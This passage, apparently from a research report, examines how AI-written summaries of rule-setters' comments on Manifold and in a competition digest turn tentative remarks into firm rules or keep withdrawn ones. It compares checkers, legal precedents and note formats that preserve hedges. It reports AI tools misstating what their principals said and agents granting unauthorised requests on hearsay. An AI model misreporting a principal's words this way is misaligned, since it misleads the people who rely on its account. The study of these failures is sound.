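The first comment uses the same hedge as the organiser's remark about a fifth team member, and the tool made the same mistake as the faulty digest. It also left out the request for ideas, which was the clearest sign that the creator hadn't decided. The update presented both tentative halves of the sentence as settled, the first as a permission and the second, which began "except maybe", as an exclusion.

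This could have affected real bets. The update was still in the description months later, when a commenter pointed to a post where Kokotajlo wrote, in a reply about a new OpenAI model, that his timelines were now "a bit longer still". Someone who thought this amounted to "just barely" would have had a firm reason to bet on NO under the update, although under the creator's comment even "just barely" might have been enough for YES.

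In its first update on Bayesian's question, the tool preserved uncertainty by stating that the choice between the two scores was still open. A trader had assumed that the highest reported score would apply, and the tool rightly didn't make this a rule. But the second update turned an intuition into a commitment, although it kept the condition that the best system must be unclear. Both updates have the same date, so a reader could easily take the second as Bayesian's final answer to the question the first left open.

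The Fable update is a milder case. It kept some doubt about the reason (Fable "appears to be Mythos-class") but dropped the question mark and made the conclusion firm. The creator later resolved the Claude Mythos answer YES, so anyone who trusted the update lost nothing.

Another update on the same question has a different fault. One answer was "Minimax M3 (or any Minimax model)". In late May, the creator wrote that "if this is released in May" (probably meaning M3), the answer would be void and there would be a new one for "non-M3 models". The update instead applied the rule to a model "referenced in context as non-M3", which is close to the opposite. In June, a trader complained that the creator had counted M3 as a June release despite a date of 31 May. The May comment was the obvious rule to cite, but anyone who looked for it in the updates would have found a rule about some other model.

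None of the eight updates reports a withdrawal, so they don't show how the tool handles reversals. Creators can also change the rules without the tool. In the thread about Kokotajlo, traders asked which releases counted and what "increase" meant. The creator promised to edit the description, and the criteria now cover both points in the main text.

Manifold's *OpenAI (props)* gives an AI system a much larger role. Traders can type a command to ask what an answer means, and the system rewrites the text if it finds it ambiguous. Another command asks it to check whether an answer should resolve. When a trader reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, the system found the release date and resolved that answer YES. The question's creator has in effect let the system make the rules. Its clarifications don't summarize a human creator's remarks, so there are no comments to compare them with.

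### Polymarket's clarifications

Polymarket, a site where people bet real money, issues its own clarifications instead of having an AI tool derive them from comments. Polymarket Guide's *Clarifications* describes these as official statements that appear in a question's rules as "Additional context". Polymarket issues them when traders disagree about the wording or something happens that the rules didn't cover. In one example from the guide, Polymarket decided that the US and China both lowering their tariffs would count as a trade deal.

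Disputed outcomes go to UMA, where holders of a crypto token vote on the result. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, voters usually follow a clarification and set other arguments aside, though they have sometimes voted against one. Polymarket can issue a clarification after a dispute has started, and it typically issues only one per question.

A Manifold update can misreport what the principal said, and a reader can discover this by finding the original comment. Because a Polymarket clarification is the company's own decision, it can't misquote an earlier remark as the update about Kokotajlo did, though it may be unfair or conflict with the original rules. Polymarket can also leave a point open on purpose. When a congressional committee subpoenaed Ghislaine Maxwell for an interview in prison, traders disagreed about whether this would count as testifying before Congress,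 and Polymarket worded its clarification to keep the question undecided.

Polymarket also sometimes announces in advance that any clarification will come at a set time, such as 2 p.m., and that it will then clear the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. This keeps traders' old offers from going through under an interpretation they hadn't expected. In rare cases, Polymarket states at the start that it won't change or clarify the rules.

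Clarifications can be unreliable even when they are written deliberately. Polymarket Guide's *The Clarification Made No Sense* lists typos, wrong dates and statements that made little sense, all since early 2025. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* describes a dispute in which a trader objected that a clarification covered a chief executive's leave but left out the appointment of an interim replacement. Polymarket also has an interest in the wording, and according to the guide, it sometimes limits a clarification just enough to keep people trading. Since August 2025, its clarifications have been longer and have included sources and reasons.

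People can also lose sight of a ruling's scope and be misled when they apply its conclusion to another question without the reasons behind it. In 2025, Polymarket ruled that Elon Musk was no longer head of the Department of Government Efficiency because the White House had described him as an employee of the White House Office. Polymarket Guide suggests that this ruling may also guide questions about whether Musk had left the Trump administration. That seems doubtful, since the same statement placed him inside the White House.

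The guide also gives a confusing account of the dispute over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. It states that Polymarket issued no clarification, but later describes one saying that credible reports had reached no consensus. A trader who wanted to use the case as a precedent would have to find Polymarket's original statements.

### Which text binds

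When a summary and its source disagree, someone has to decide which one counts. Manifold's rules allow moderators to correct a blatant error, where everyone agrees that a resolution is wrong based on the criteria. If the creator's interpretation is defensible, "even if poorly", moderators may comment but should leave the decision alone.

Suppose Kokotajlo had said that new models "just barely" influenced his forecast, and the creator had resolved the question YES. A trader who relied on the update would have called this a clear error. The creator could have pointed to the words "except maybe", and the moderators would probably have let the resolution stand, so the trader would have taken a loss because of the tool's mistake.

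The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem with a summary written by a person. The Court's Reporter of Decisions prepares a syllabus, or headnote, for its published opinions. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), one side relied on the headnote of an earlier case. The Court answered that a headnote gives the reporter's understanding of the decision, not the decision itself. It added that the reporter had misinterpreted the scope of the earlier decision. Each syllabus now carries a notice that it is not part of the opinion.

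The Court also mentioned that some states had adopted a different rule by statute. So a summary can have legal force if someone with the authority to grant it does so. The competition's organiser could likewise announce that the digest is binding or that the original posts prevail. If the organiser says nothing, the posts have the better claim because they come from the person entitled to set the rules.

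But whoever publishes a misleading summary may still be held responsible for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered an answer from the chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to the actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel.

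Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt and that the correct policy was available through the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

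The tribunal compensated one customer who had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada's written policy didn't change. *Moffatt* is compatible with *Detroit Timber* because a summary can make its publisher liable for the loss it causes without changing the rule. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and a chatbot's answer to a customer isn't quite the same as a labelled summary of someone's comments.

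The result also depends on how easily the mistake can be corrected. Air Canada could pay the difference. If a competitor misses the real deadline because of a faulty digest, the organiser can reopen entries, but that might be unfair to teams that met the deadline.

### Whether readers check the source

Updates are useful because a trader who arrives late would otherwise have to search a long thread of jokes, bets and arguments for the creator's replies, and might miss one that changes the rule. An update also gives everyone the same text, so traders who happened to see the original exchange have less of an advantage. People only get these benefits if they rely on the update, but the more they rely on it, the more an error in it matters.

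People seldom follow the links in AI summaries on search engines. Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The searches that produced summaries may have been easier to answer, which could explain some of the difference. Someone with money at stake on the exact wording of a rule has more reason to check the source than most people doing a search.

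*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, gives more direct experimental evidence that people rely on wrong answers. Participants researched products with either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those with the language model finished faster and chose about as accurately when its information was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. AI agents have a similar weakness, since they often act on a confidently worded note regardless of its source.

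Participants in that experiment who saw colour highlighting on parts of the answer that might be wrong spotted substantially more errors and made better decisions. The highlighting showed them which statements to check, whereas a label that only identifies a text as AI-generated does not. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that such labels made people rate headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, so the labels made readers more doubtful without helping them tell which headlines to doubt.

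Neither experiment tested rules that change, and there seem to be no published studies of whether Manifold's traders read the original comment before they bet. In Manifold's *Should LLM generated market description text be clearly labeled?*, users discussed descriptions that creators can generate by clicking a button. One user wanted a label to know whether the creator had spent more than five seconds on the question. They also warned that such descriptions are often contradictory, and that creators' later "corrections" in the comments can change the odds dramatically.

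Manifold already labels its updates, but the label is general. The accurate update about GPT-5's release and the hardened one about Kokotajlo's forecast both appear as an "AI summary of creator comment".

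## How to check whether standing and status survived

The general label on Manifold's updates would matter less if someone compared each update with the creator's comment before traders relied on it. Software can do part of this work, but researchers built most of the available checks to catch invented facts. Those checks may miss an update that turns a tentative comment into a firm statement, because almost everything in the update comes from the source.

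### Three kinds of automatic check

The first line of the faulty digest, "Teams may have up to five members", is a useful test case because it turns Monday's tentative "I'm leaning towards allowing a fifth member for design" into a rule.

An entailment check uses a model to decide whether one text follows from another. According to *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), early versions compared the summary with the whole document at once and often did poorly. Other versions compare smaller pieces and combine the results. A correct entailment check rejects the digest's line, because leaning towards a change isn't the same as making it. Comparing pieces can hide a reversal, though. Tuesday's message on its own supports the 18:00 deadline, and a check that keeps only the best-supported result would never compare it with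 Wednesday's.

A question-answering check picks out key phrases in the summary, writes questions about them, has a model answer those questions from the source, and looks for answers that don't match the summary. Here one question might be "How many members may a team have?" The original rule gives four, so the check would catch the error, but if the model sees only Monday's remark, it could easily answer "five" and the line would pass. The check wouldn't test how sure the organiser was, because the digest contains no phrase about certainty to build a question from. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) reports that answering models also have trouble with hypothetical statements, including ones with "may" or "might".

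The third kind of check gives a language model the source, the summary and instructions for judging them. The verdict depends heavily on those instructions. *Averaging Bias* instructs the judge to be strict and to reject a sentence when in doubt, but its prompt also allows paraphrasing and includes the words "only factual content matters". A judge following this prompt could reject the line about the fifth member because the organiser never gave permission, or accept it by treating "I'm leaning towards" as a matter of style.

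The two meanings of "may" make all three checks harder. A checker that reads "may" in the digest's line as possibility rather than permission will classify the line as being as tentative as the organiser's remark. Rewording the line as "Teams are allowed up to five members" before running the check avoids this.

### Do these checks catch hardening?

Kwon's claim that factuality metrics score hardened statements as correct can't be right about every metric, since "may be allowed" doesn't entail "is allowed" and a metric that tests entailment correctly would mark the second as unsupported. Kwon also didn't run any standard factuality metric on hardened statements. The evidence on whether real checkers apply this logic correctly is mostly old or indirect.

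The most direct test is in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023), which added each of nine adverbs, such as "allegedly", "possibly" and "probably", in turn to 100 sentences. Models then had to decide whether the version without the adverb was true, false or undetermined. If people were "allegedly inhabiting the home", for example, it's undetermined whether they were inhabiting it. The best model, an early version of GPT-4, got 70% of the 900 pairs right. The other models, including a newer version of GPT-4, got between 5% and 38%. People got about 98% right on a sample that covered all the study's types of inference.

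These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are little guide to how a current judge would perform. The drop between two versions of GPT-4 is still a good reason to repeat such a test whenever the model changes.

*TofuEval* compared specialised metrics with language models as judges of meeting and interview summaries. The specialised metrics, which used entailment or question answering, caught a larger share of the errors in every category, including opinions stated as facts and wrong tense or modality. GPT-4 was usually more accurate overall because it raised fewer false alarms. Neither did well on the main topics of council meetings, with a balanced accuracy on individual sentences of 67.5% for GPT-4 and 63.9% for the best specialised metric. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on good and bad sentences, so guessing gets 50%.

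More recent work gives little reason to trust a single metric score. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an entailment score for summaries of clinical trials had a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings of 51 summaries, and it was worst at tracking unsupported claims. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that scores shifted when a summary was reworded without changing its meaning. Rewordings that used a negation caused particular trouble, and so did legal texts for one of the metrics. A metric with this weakness might score "Entries close at midnight" and "Entries do not stay open past midnight" differently.

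Scores can also rise when a summary's errors remain. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that, for most metrics, adding random sentences from the source to faulty summaries often raised the score as much as correcting the error did. A digest that wrongly gives the limit as five members could therefore score better if it also repeated the original limit of four.

Kwon's checking tool, also called FACTWASH, looks for lost hedges and attributions. In a test on 4,800 sentences from FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people have labelled the factual errors, the tool flagged 37.5% of the sentences that all three annotators had considered clean. Some of these were false alarms, but Kwon also notes that a news summary can reasonably drop "according to the AP", whereas a stored note shouldn't. This supports the claim about metrics only indirectly.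 Developers often judge a metric by how well it agrees with such annotators, and if those annotators accept lost attributions, a metric that agrees with them won't penalize the losses either.

Anyone who plans to rely on a checker can test it with minimal pairs. In *BUMP* (2022), annotators introduced one error into a summary, for instance by changing "homegrown" to "foreign". The researchers then checked whether each metric scored the altered version lower. For rules, one pair could be "The organiser is considering a fifth member" and "The organiser has allowed a fifth member". Testing a few dozen pairs like this would show more about how useful a checker is for digests than its published accuracy on news would.

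### How FACTWASH compares a note with its source

Kwon designed FACTWASH to check memory notes before a system stores them, but the same steps work for a digest. The basic version of FACTWASH uses word lists and fixed rules, with no language model.

It first matches each sentence of the note with the source sentence that shares the most content words, then runs seven checks on each pair.

| Check | What it looks for |
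|---|---|
| Polarity | The source denied something that the note asserts |
| Condition | The note has dropped an "if" |
| Hedge | The source hedged and the note doesn't |
| Attribution | The note no longer shows who made the claim |
| Temporal | The source gave a date and the note doesn't |
| Brittle | The note keeps a conclusion but not the figures behind it |
| Truncated | The figures in the note no longer produce its total |

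The hedge check covers the matched sentence and its neighbors, because writers often express doubt in a separate sentence. The polarity and attribution checks cover only the matched sentence. When they also covered the neighbors, a "not" in one sentence was treated as denying the claim in the next. Kwon found this mistake through the FRANK test. Fixing it, along with a word list that included "says" but not "say", reduced the share of clean sentences flagged from 65% to 37.5%.

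The tool then gives one of five verdicts, which include "pass" and "pass with flags". The verdict is "rewrite" if the note has lost something that an edit could restore, such as a hedge, and "reject" if it has lost the basis that someone would need to correct it later.

The fifth verdict, "uncheckable", means no source sentence was similar enough to compare. Kwon recommends keeping such notes but recording them as unverified. Many simpler checkers have only two outcomes, so they must count a sentence they can't match as either right or wrong.

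The checks would probably give different results for the three lines of the faulty digest. "No late entries" closely matches Thursday's remark, and the hedge check should detect the missing "probably". The condition check should also detect the missing exception if its list includes "unless".

"Teams may have up to five members" shares more words with the original rule, "Teams have up to four members", than with Monday's remark. The original rule contains no hedge, so if the tool compares the line with that rule, the line could pass unless Monday's remark comes right after the rule in the text the tool receives.

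The 18:00 deadline would almost certainly pass all seven FACTWASH checks, because it matches Tuesday's message nearly word for word and no check covers whether a later message withdrew that one. FACTWASH can help find hardening, but it doesn't test for stale rules.

It also doesn't try to detect broadened or weakened statements, and its detailed reports list both as unchecked. Kwon tried to detect broadening by looking for dropped modifiers, as when access to "the test server" becomes "server access". The method flagged 86 of 89 notes that should have passed, because summaries routinely drop modifiers. The same problem would arise with a summary that leaves out "for design".

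### Why a word list works for "not" but not for "I heard"

Kwon tested the word lists on 105,596 sentences in which other researchers had marked negations, hedges and similar cues. Precision is the share of the tool's detections that are correct, recall is the share of real cases it finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Cue | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
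| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Conditions | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

English has a small set of common negating words. Kwon searched half of the documents for any missing from the list and found only three worth adding, which raised recall on the other half from 0.88 to 0.94. The same search for attributions raised recall only from 0.42 to 0.49, because people can say where they heard something in too many ways to list ("a little bird told me", "word in the corridor is").

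Adding terms to the list didn't solve this. Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions and added forty terms to catch them. Recall on that set rose from 25% to 92%, but on a second set of new phrasings it was 14%. Three more rounds of additions raised it to 29% by catching two more of the fourteen phrases.

Even for negation, the result covers only explicit cues. Kwon notes that "fail to" and "lack" also deny things without a negating word. Withdrawals, too, often contain no "not", as in "scrap the 18:00 thing", "never mind", "ignore my last message" and "on second thoughts, midnight". A list of withdrawal phrases would probably fall short in the same way as the list of attributions, though nobody seems to have measured this.

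A language model can fill part of the gap without judging the summary. Kwon calls this optional component a witness. It receives one sentence and reports whether the sentence hedges and whether it attributes the claim to someone. It must also quote the words that led to its answer, and the software discards the answer if those words aren't in the sentence. The model never receives the other text, and ordinary code does the comparison.

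On 200 sentences for each task, the witness raised recall from 0.62 to 0.79 for hedges and from 0.45 to 0.60 for attributions, with almost no change in precision. These figures are for spotting cues in single sentences. In the released tool, the witness can only cancel or soften objections from the word lists, so it reduces false alarms but finds no additional lost hedges.

### The tool against a model judge

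A simpler approach is to show a language model both texts and ask whether the note would mislead a later reader. Kwon compared this with the word-list tool on two sets of notes. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Notes | Checker | Bad notes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 real notes, 20 of them bad | FACTWASH | 19 (recall 0.95) | 7 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 (0.30) | 0 |
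| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 (0.50) | 1 |
| 46 notes with unusual phrasing, 26 of them bad | FACTWASH | 15 (0.58) | 0 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 (0.92) | 0 |

The tool caught far more of the bad notes that a memory system had actually written, while the judge did much better on phrasings designed to get past a word list. The judge's explanations suggest that it missed so many real ones because it approved notes for capturing "the core fact", which most hardened statements do. It reacted to conspicuous markers like "rumor has it" but often let a plausible note through.

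The tool had an advantage on the real notes, however, because Kwon had chosen its matching threshold using notes from the same collection. The 0.95 is therefore probably higher than it would be on new notes. On the Enron emails, only about a third of the tool's flags were on notes that Kwon also considered bad. Lost hedges were rare in those emails, so most flags concerned harmless omissions. The judge had only one prompt, and another might have worked better.

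Kwon tried something close to a combination of the two approaches by letting the witness raise its own objections. Recall reached 93% on the unusual phrasings, but on the real notes the witness raised three new objections and all three were wrong. The test was small, but it shows that tuning a checker on invented examples alone can be misleading.

### More specific questions for a judge

A broad question such as "Would this mislead someone?" leaves the judge to decide what matters. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) replaced one broad verdict with 30 narrower questions, generated by a language model and grouped under five headings. A judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. The software averages the scores under each heading, and a small model trained on English examples turns the averages into a verdict.

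The six questions under the heading "Certainty Calibration" ask, in shortened form:

- Does the summary present an uncertain, tentative or conditional claim as definite?
- Does it add confidence or precision that the source doesn't support, with words like "proves" or "exactly"?
- Does it keep the strength of words like "likely" and "possible"?
- Does it drop hedges such as "may" or "suggests" and so overstate a conclusion?
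- Does it keep claims attached to the people or evidence they came from?
- Does it turn a hypothesis or an early finding into an established fact?

With Qwen3 235B, the full method averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy on news summaries in eight languages, compared with 70.1% for a direct request for a verdict. Sheth and colleagues don't report separate accuracy for the certainty questions, so the improvement can't be credited to them. Several questions under other headings cover the same error. Averaging the answers can hide a single serious mistake, so a yes to one question about a deadline should be enough to stop a digest.

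Other questions in the set ask whether a summary reports a planned event as one that has happened, or leaves out a condition that changes the meaning. These are good models for questions about rules, so the questions below follow the same pattern, with "yes" always meaning an error. They are suggestions, and no study has measured how accurately judges answer them.

| Subject | Question | Example of an error |
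|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Does the summary present as in force a rule that the principal later withdrew or replaced? | "Entries must be in by 18:00" |
| Reversal | Does it apply a withdrawal to a different rule? | It cancels the deadline for sketches instead of the one for entries |
| Reversal | Does it treat a doubt about a rule as a withdrawal? | "Should we drop the fee?" becomes "The fee no longer applies" |
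| Force | Does it change what a rule obliges, forbids, permits or recommends? | "May have five members" becomes "must have five members" |
| Date | Does it present a rule as current before it starts or after it ends? | In April, it allows the five-person teams that become legal in June |
| Date | Does it confuse the day of an announcement with the day a rule takes effect? | "The limit changed on 1 March" |
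| Date | Does it leave out people who remain under the old rule? | It tells teams that registered in May to add a fifth member |

To answer the questions about reversals, the judge needs the whole thread in order, with the date and author of each message. It should also quote the principal's latest message on the subject, so that software can confirm the message exists. Kwon's judge quoted the source for 89 of 90 notes without being asked, so this requirement shouldn't be hard to meet.

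For certainty alone, *From 'May' to 'Is'* offers a more thoroughly tested method. A judge compares the original and rewritten sentences, labeled "Text A" and "Text B", and decides which expresses more certainty. It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If it picks a different sentence each time, the pair counts as a tie. Older tools that score each text separately gave almost everything high scores, which made it hard to distinguish moderate from strong certainty.

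The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the consensus of human annotators, compared with 0.34 for the average single annotator. The annotators agreed only weakly with one another (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), so doing better than one of them is a modest achievement. The method assumes that someone has already paired the two sentences. The researchers automated this step for longer documents but did not validate that version with human raters.

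### Measuring a system by hand

A checker can help catch errors in individual digests, but estimating a system's hardening rate and stale-rule rate requires careful labeling by people. The procedure has four steps.

1. One rater reads the source thread and labels every remark by the principal: tentative or settled, in force or withdrawn, with its force, conditions and dates.
2. A second person finds the statement in the summary that corresponds to each remark, or records that there is none.
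3. Another rater labels those statements as they read on their own, without seeing the source.
4. The tester puts the pairs of labels in a table and calculates the rates.

The rater in step 3 records only the status that the digest's wording conveys, and doesn't have to detect errors. "Entries must be in by 18:00" reads as a rule in force, so the rater labels it "in force". The tester then finds the error by comparing this label with "withdrawn" from step 1. The rater works without seeing the thread, because someone who had seen it might read a doubt into the digest that its words don't express.

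Raters shouldn't see an AI system's verdict either. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, rechecked labels from an earlier dataset whose annotators had seen a model's suggestions. Of the wrong labels, 95% matched the suggestion. In their own dataset, annotators saw arguments for and against each sentence, and the labels were considerably more accurate.

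Suppose a tester collects 40 threads in which principals made 250 remarks, 100 tentative and 150 settled. The summaries give these results:

| Remark in the source | Reads as tentative | Reads as settled | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative | 45 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| Settled | 4 | 96 | 50 | 150 |

The summaries kept 60 tentative remarks and presented 15 of them as settled, a hardening rate of 25%. They softened 4 of the 100 settled remarks they kept, or 4%. With only 60 cases, the 95% interval for the hardening rate runs from about 16% to 37%. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because remarks from the same thread aren't independent and one summary can harden three of them at once.

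The labels themselves add more uncertainty. Suppose two raters label the 60 statements separately. Both choose "tentative" for 40 and "settled" for 11, and they disagree on 9. They agree on 51 of 60, or 85%, but some of that would happen by chance. If the first rater chose "tentative" 45 times and the second 44 times, the expected chance agreement is

(45/60 × 44/60) + (15/60 × 16/60) ≈ 0.62

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

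κ = (0.85 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.61

This level of agreement is respectable for this kind of work. Min and colleagues' annotators reached 0.58 on a similar measure when judging whether sentences were faithful. But the hardening rate still depends on the nine disputed statements. It would be 11 of 60 (18%) if all nine were tentative and 20 of 60 (33%) if all were settled. A report should give this range as well as the rate calculated after the raters resolve their disagreements.

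Suppose the principals later withdrew 50 of the settled remarks, and the summaries present none of them as in force. The stale-rule rate is 0 of 50, but the system's true rate could still be as high as about 6%. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 withdrawals without an error.

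A tester who needs that many cases may want an AI judge to label most of them. Such judges can be very consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by AI agents eight times each and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. But the disagreements were concentrated on the distinction behind the study's main result, so a high average can hide inconsistency where it matters most.

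Consistency isn't accuracy either. A judge can make the same mistake eight times. The tester therefore needs a sample with human labels to find out how often the judge catches real errors (its recall, *R*) and how often it objects to correct statements (*F*). The true rate is then approximately

true rate = (reported rate − *F*) ÷ (*R* − *F*)

A judge that caught 30% of the errors with no false alarms, as Haiku did on Kwon's real notes, would measure a true hardening rate of 25% as 7.5%.

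### Counting what the summary leaves out

All three kinds of automatic check usually start from a sentence in the summary, so they can't detect omissions. For this reason, Min and colleagues separately score faithfulness, the share of summary sentences that are accurate, and completeness, the share of the source's key facts that the summary contains. In their English tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest faithfulness of eight systems, at 89%, but its summaries contained only 53% of the key facts.

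In the worked example, the summaries omit 40 of the 100 tentative remarks. If they had also omitted the 15 they hardened, the hardening rate would have fallen from 25% to zero, even though no remark was reported more accurately. Kwon's scoring program guards against this by reporting three figures together: the share of checkable notes with an objection, the share it couldn't match to a source, and the share of sources for which the system stored nothing.

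Absences also make the stale-rule result weaker evidence. Suppose the summaries correctly described 20 of the 50 withdrawn rules as withdrawn and left out the other 30. A summary can't present a rule as in force if it leaves the rule out, so only 20 cases tested whether the system describes withdrawals correctly. By the rule of three, its error rate when it mentions a withdrawn rule could still be as high as about 15%.

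The 30 absences, where a summary leaves out a withdrawal, mislead only readers who already know the old rule, so the tester should separately count the cases where readers had seen that rule in the channel or in an earlier digest.

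## Ways of writing updates that keep standing and status

Checks catch errors after a system has written an update. Changing how the system records the principal's remarks can prevent some of those errors, and researchers have tested several ways to do this. Most of the tests used notes for AI agents, so applying the results to digests for people is partly guesswork.

### Labelled fields

A note can give a claim's standing in brackets, as in "Teams can have a fifth member for design (per the organiser; undecided)." It can also put the same information in labelled fields:

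- Claim: Teams can have a fifth member for design
- Source: the organiser
- Certainty: undecided

In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon tested which form survives better when a model condenses notes. The 60 claims covered seven kinds of material, including project notes, medicine and news, and each claim appeared in both forms with identical content. A model had to condense eight notes, one of which contained the claim, into 25 or 12 words. The same model then read only the condensed text and judged whether the claim appeared as a fact, with its uncertainty, or not at all.

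| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty kept, labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% | 28.6% |
| Uncertainty kept, brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% | 13.1% |
| Claims where fields did better | 37 | 30 | 38 |
| Claims where brackets did better | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The last column is a replication. An earlier test with ten claims about office work had shown no clear difference, and Kwon wrote the other fifty claims after seeing that result, so they might have favoured the fields by accident. Before running the replication, Kwon published a prediction that fields would do better by 8 to 25 percentage points. They did better by 15.6. Kwon also wrote the new claims, though, and a set written by someone else would be stronger evidence.

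The table counts a dropped claim as a failure, so it doesn't show how often Haiku kept a claim but removed its uncertainty. With fields and a 25-word limit, Haiku kept the claim with its uncertainty 44% of the time, stated it as bare fact 11% of the time and dropped it 45% of the time. So about 20% of the claims it kept had lost their uncertainty, compared with about 57% for the bracketed form.

The result depends on these tight limits, which leave one and a half to three words per note. With more room, the difference was small, and in an early test the strongest model kept the uncertainty every time in both forms. A digest of the competition would rarely be that short. Labels are likely to matter more in memory systems and in agents that repeatedly condense their own history.

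Labelled fields are slightly longer than brackets and put each part on its own line, so Kwon tried four more forms to find out what made the difference. Adding labels to otherwise identical lines raised retention by 9.7 points with Haiku and 12.8 with Sonnet. Padding the bracketed note with the sentence "Filed with the rest" helped neither model. The evidence for labels comes only from model judges, because the second measure, a word-list tool, can't detect "Certainty: rumor" as a hedge.

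Full sentences such as "This came from the organiser. It is undecided" did about as well as labelled fields, though the test couldn't show that the two are equal. Digest writers can therefore use ordinary prose, as long as they don't put the doubt in brackets. But a memory system that extracts one fact at a time might still drop the second sentence, as can happen with "Alice has admin. Not sure though."

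Fields worked worst when sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team said the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, while the account plan named Berlin. A single source field had to hold both, which again reduced the disagreement to a short clause. The same would happen if a co-organiser posted a different deadline. A record with room for several sources might solve this, but Kwon hasn't tested one. A rule would also need fields for its force, status and conditions, which would make the record longer than any in the experiment.

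One advantage of fields is that ordinary software can check them. It can flag an update if the certainty field reads "asserted" when the original remark contains a hedge, or if the source field is empty when the remark names a speaker. But the software has to recognise the hedge, so a rumour in unusual words could pass as "asserted".

### An instruction to preserve hedges

Even when a summary keeps an "unverified" label, agents often act on the confident sentence next to it. Rewording the claim above as "The organiser is considering a fifth member for design" puts the doubt in the sentence, and the label can stay too.

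In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon tried to get this kind of wording by changing a model's instruction for writing stored notes. The new instruction was to keep hedges, attributions and phrases like "last week", and to "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". The agent then used the notes to decide access requests, and could escalate a request to a person if it was unsure.

| Notes from hedged hearsay | Default instruction | Hedge-preserving instruction |
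|---|---|---|
| Wrongly granted | 45% | 10% |
| Escalated | 35% | 70% |

Wrong grants fell by 35 percentage points and escalations rose by the same amount. The instruction made the agent safer by leaving more requests for people to decide, which seems right when the only evidence is hearsay. When its notes came from confident, authoritative statements, the agent made no wrong decisions and escalated nothing, so the instruction didn't make it cautious about everything.

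This was a small test of a prompt, and the model still removed the hedge from some phrasings. Keeping the speaker's exact hearsay phrase may not be enough either. In another test, Kwon gave three models false claims with nine such phrases. With "I heard", Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted no unauthorized requests, GPT-4o mini granted 25% and Llama 3.1 70B granted 85%. With "sources say", all three granted 85%, as they did with a plain statement. A digest that repeats "I heard that fifth members are fine" is therefore less safe than one that reads "A competitor thinks fifth members are allowed, but the organiser hasn't confirmed this."

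A general request for accuracy does not replace a specific instruction about hedges, and in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests it made summaries less faithful overall.

### A separate register of instructions

An instruction such as "Don't publish anything until I tell you to" can disappear when an agent condenses its history. Wang and colleagues therefore kept such instructions in a register separate from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5 9B, read every user message as it arrived and looked for instructions meant to last. It added each one to the register as a single sentence, along with the user's original wording. Whenever the software condensed the history, it attached the register to the end of the summary.

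| Type of history | Constraints kept in summaries | Constraints kept in the register | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with register added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The compliance test had two possible answers, and agents with only the summary did little better than guessing. With the register, they scored within about two points of what they achieved when the researchers restated the constraint after the summary. The register also took little processing time, at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

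These results apply to instructions that never change. Under the paper's definition, users can revise or revoke a constraint, but the appendix describes no step for removing one from the register. The small model receives the existing entries only to avoid adding duplicates, and new entries go at the end.

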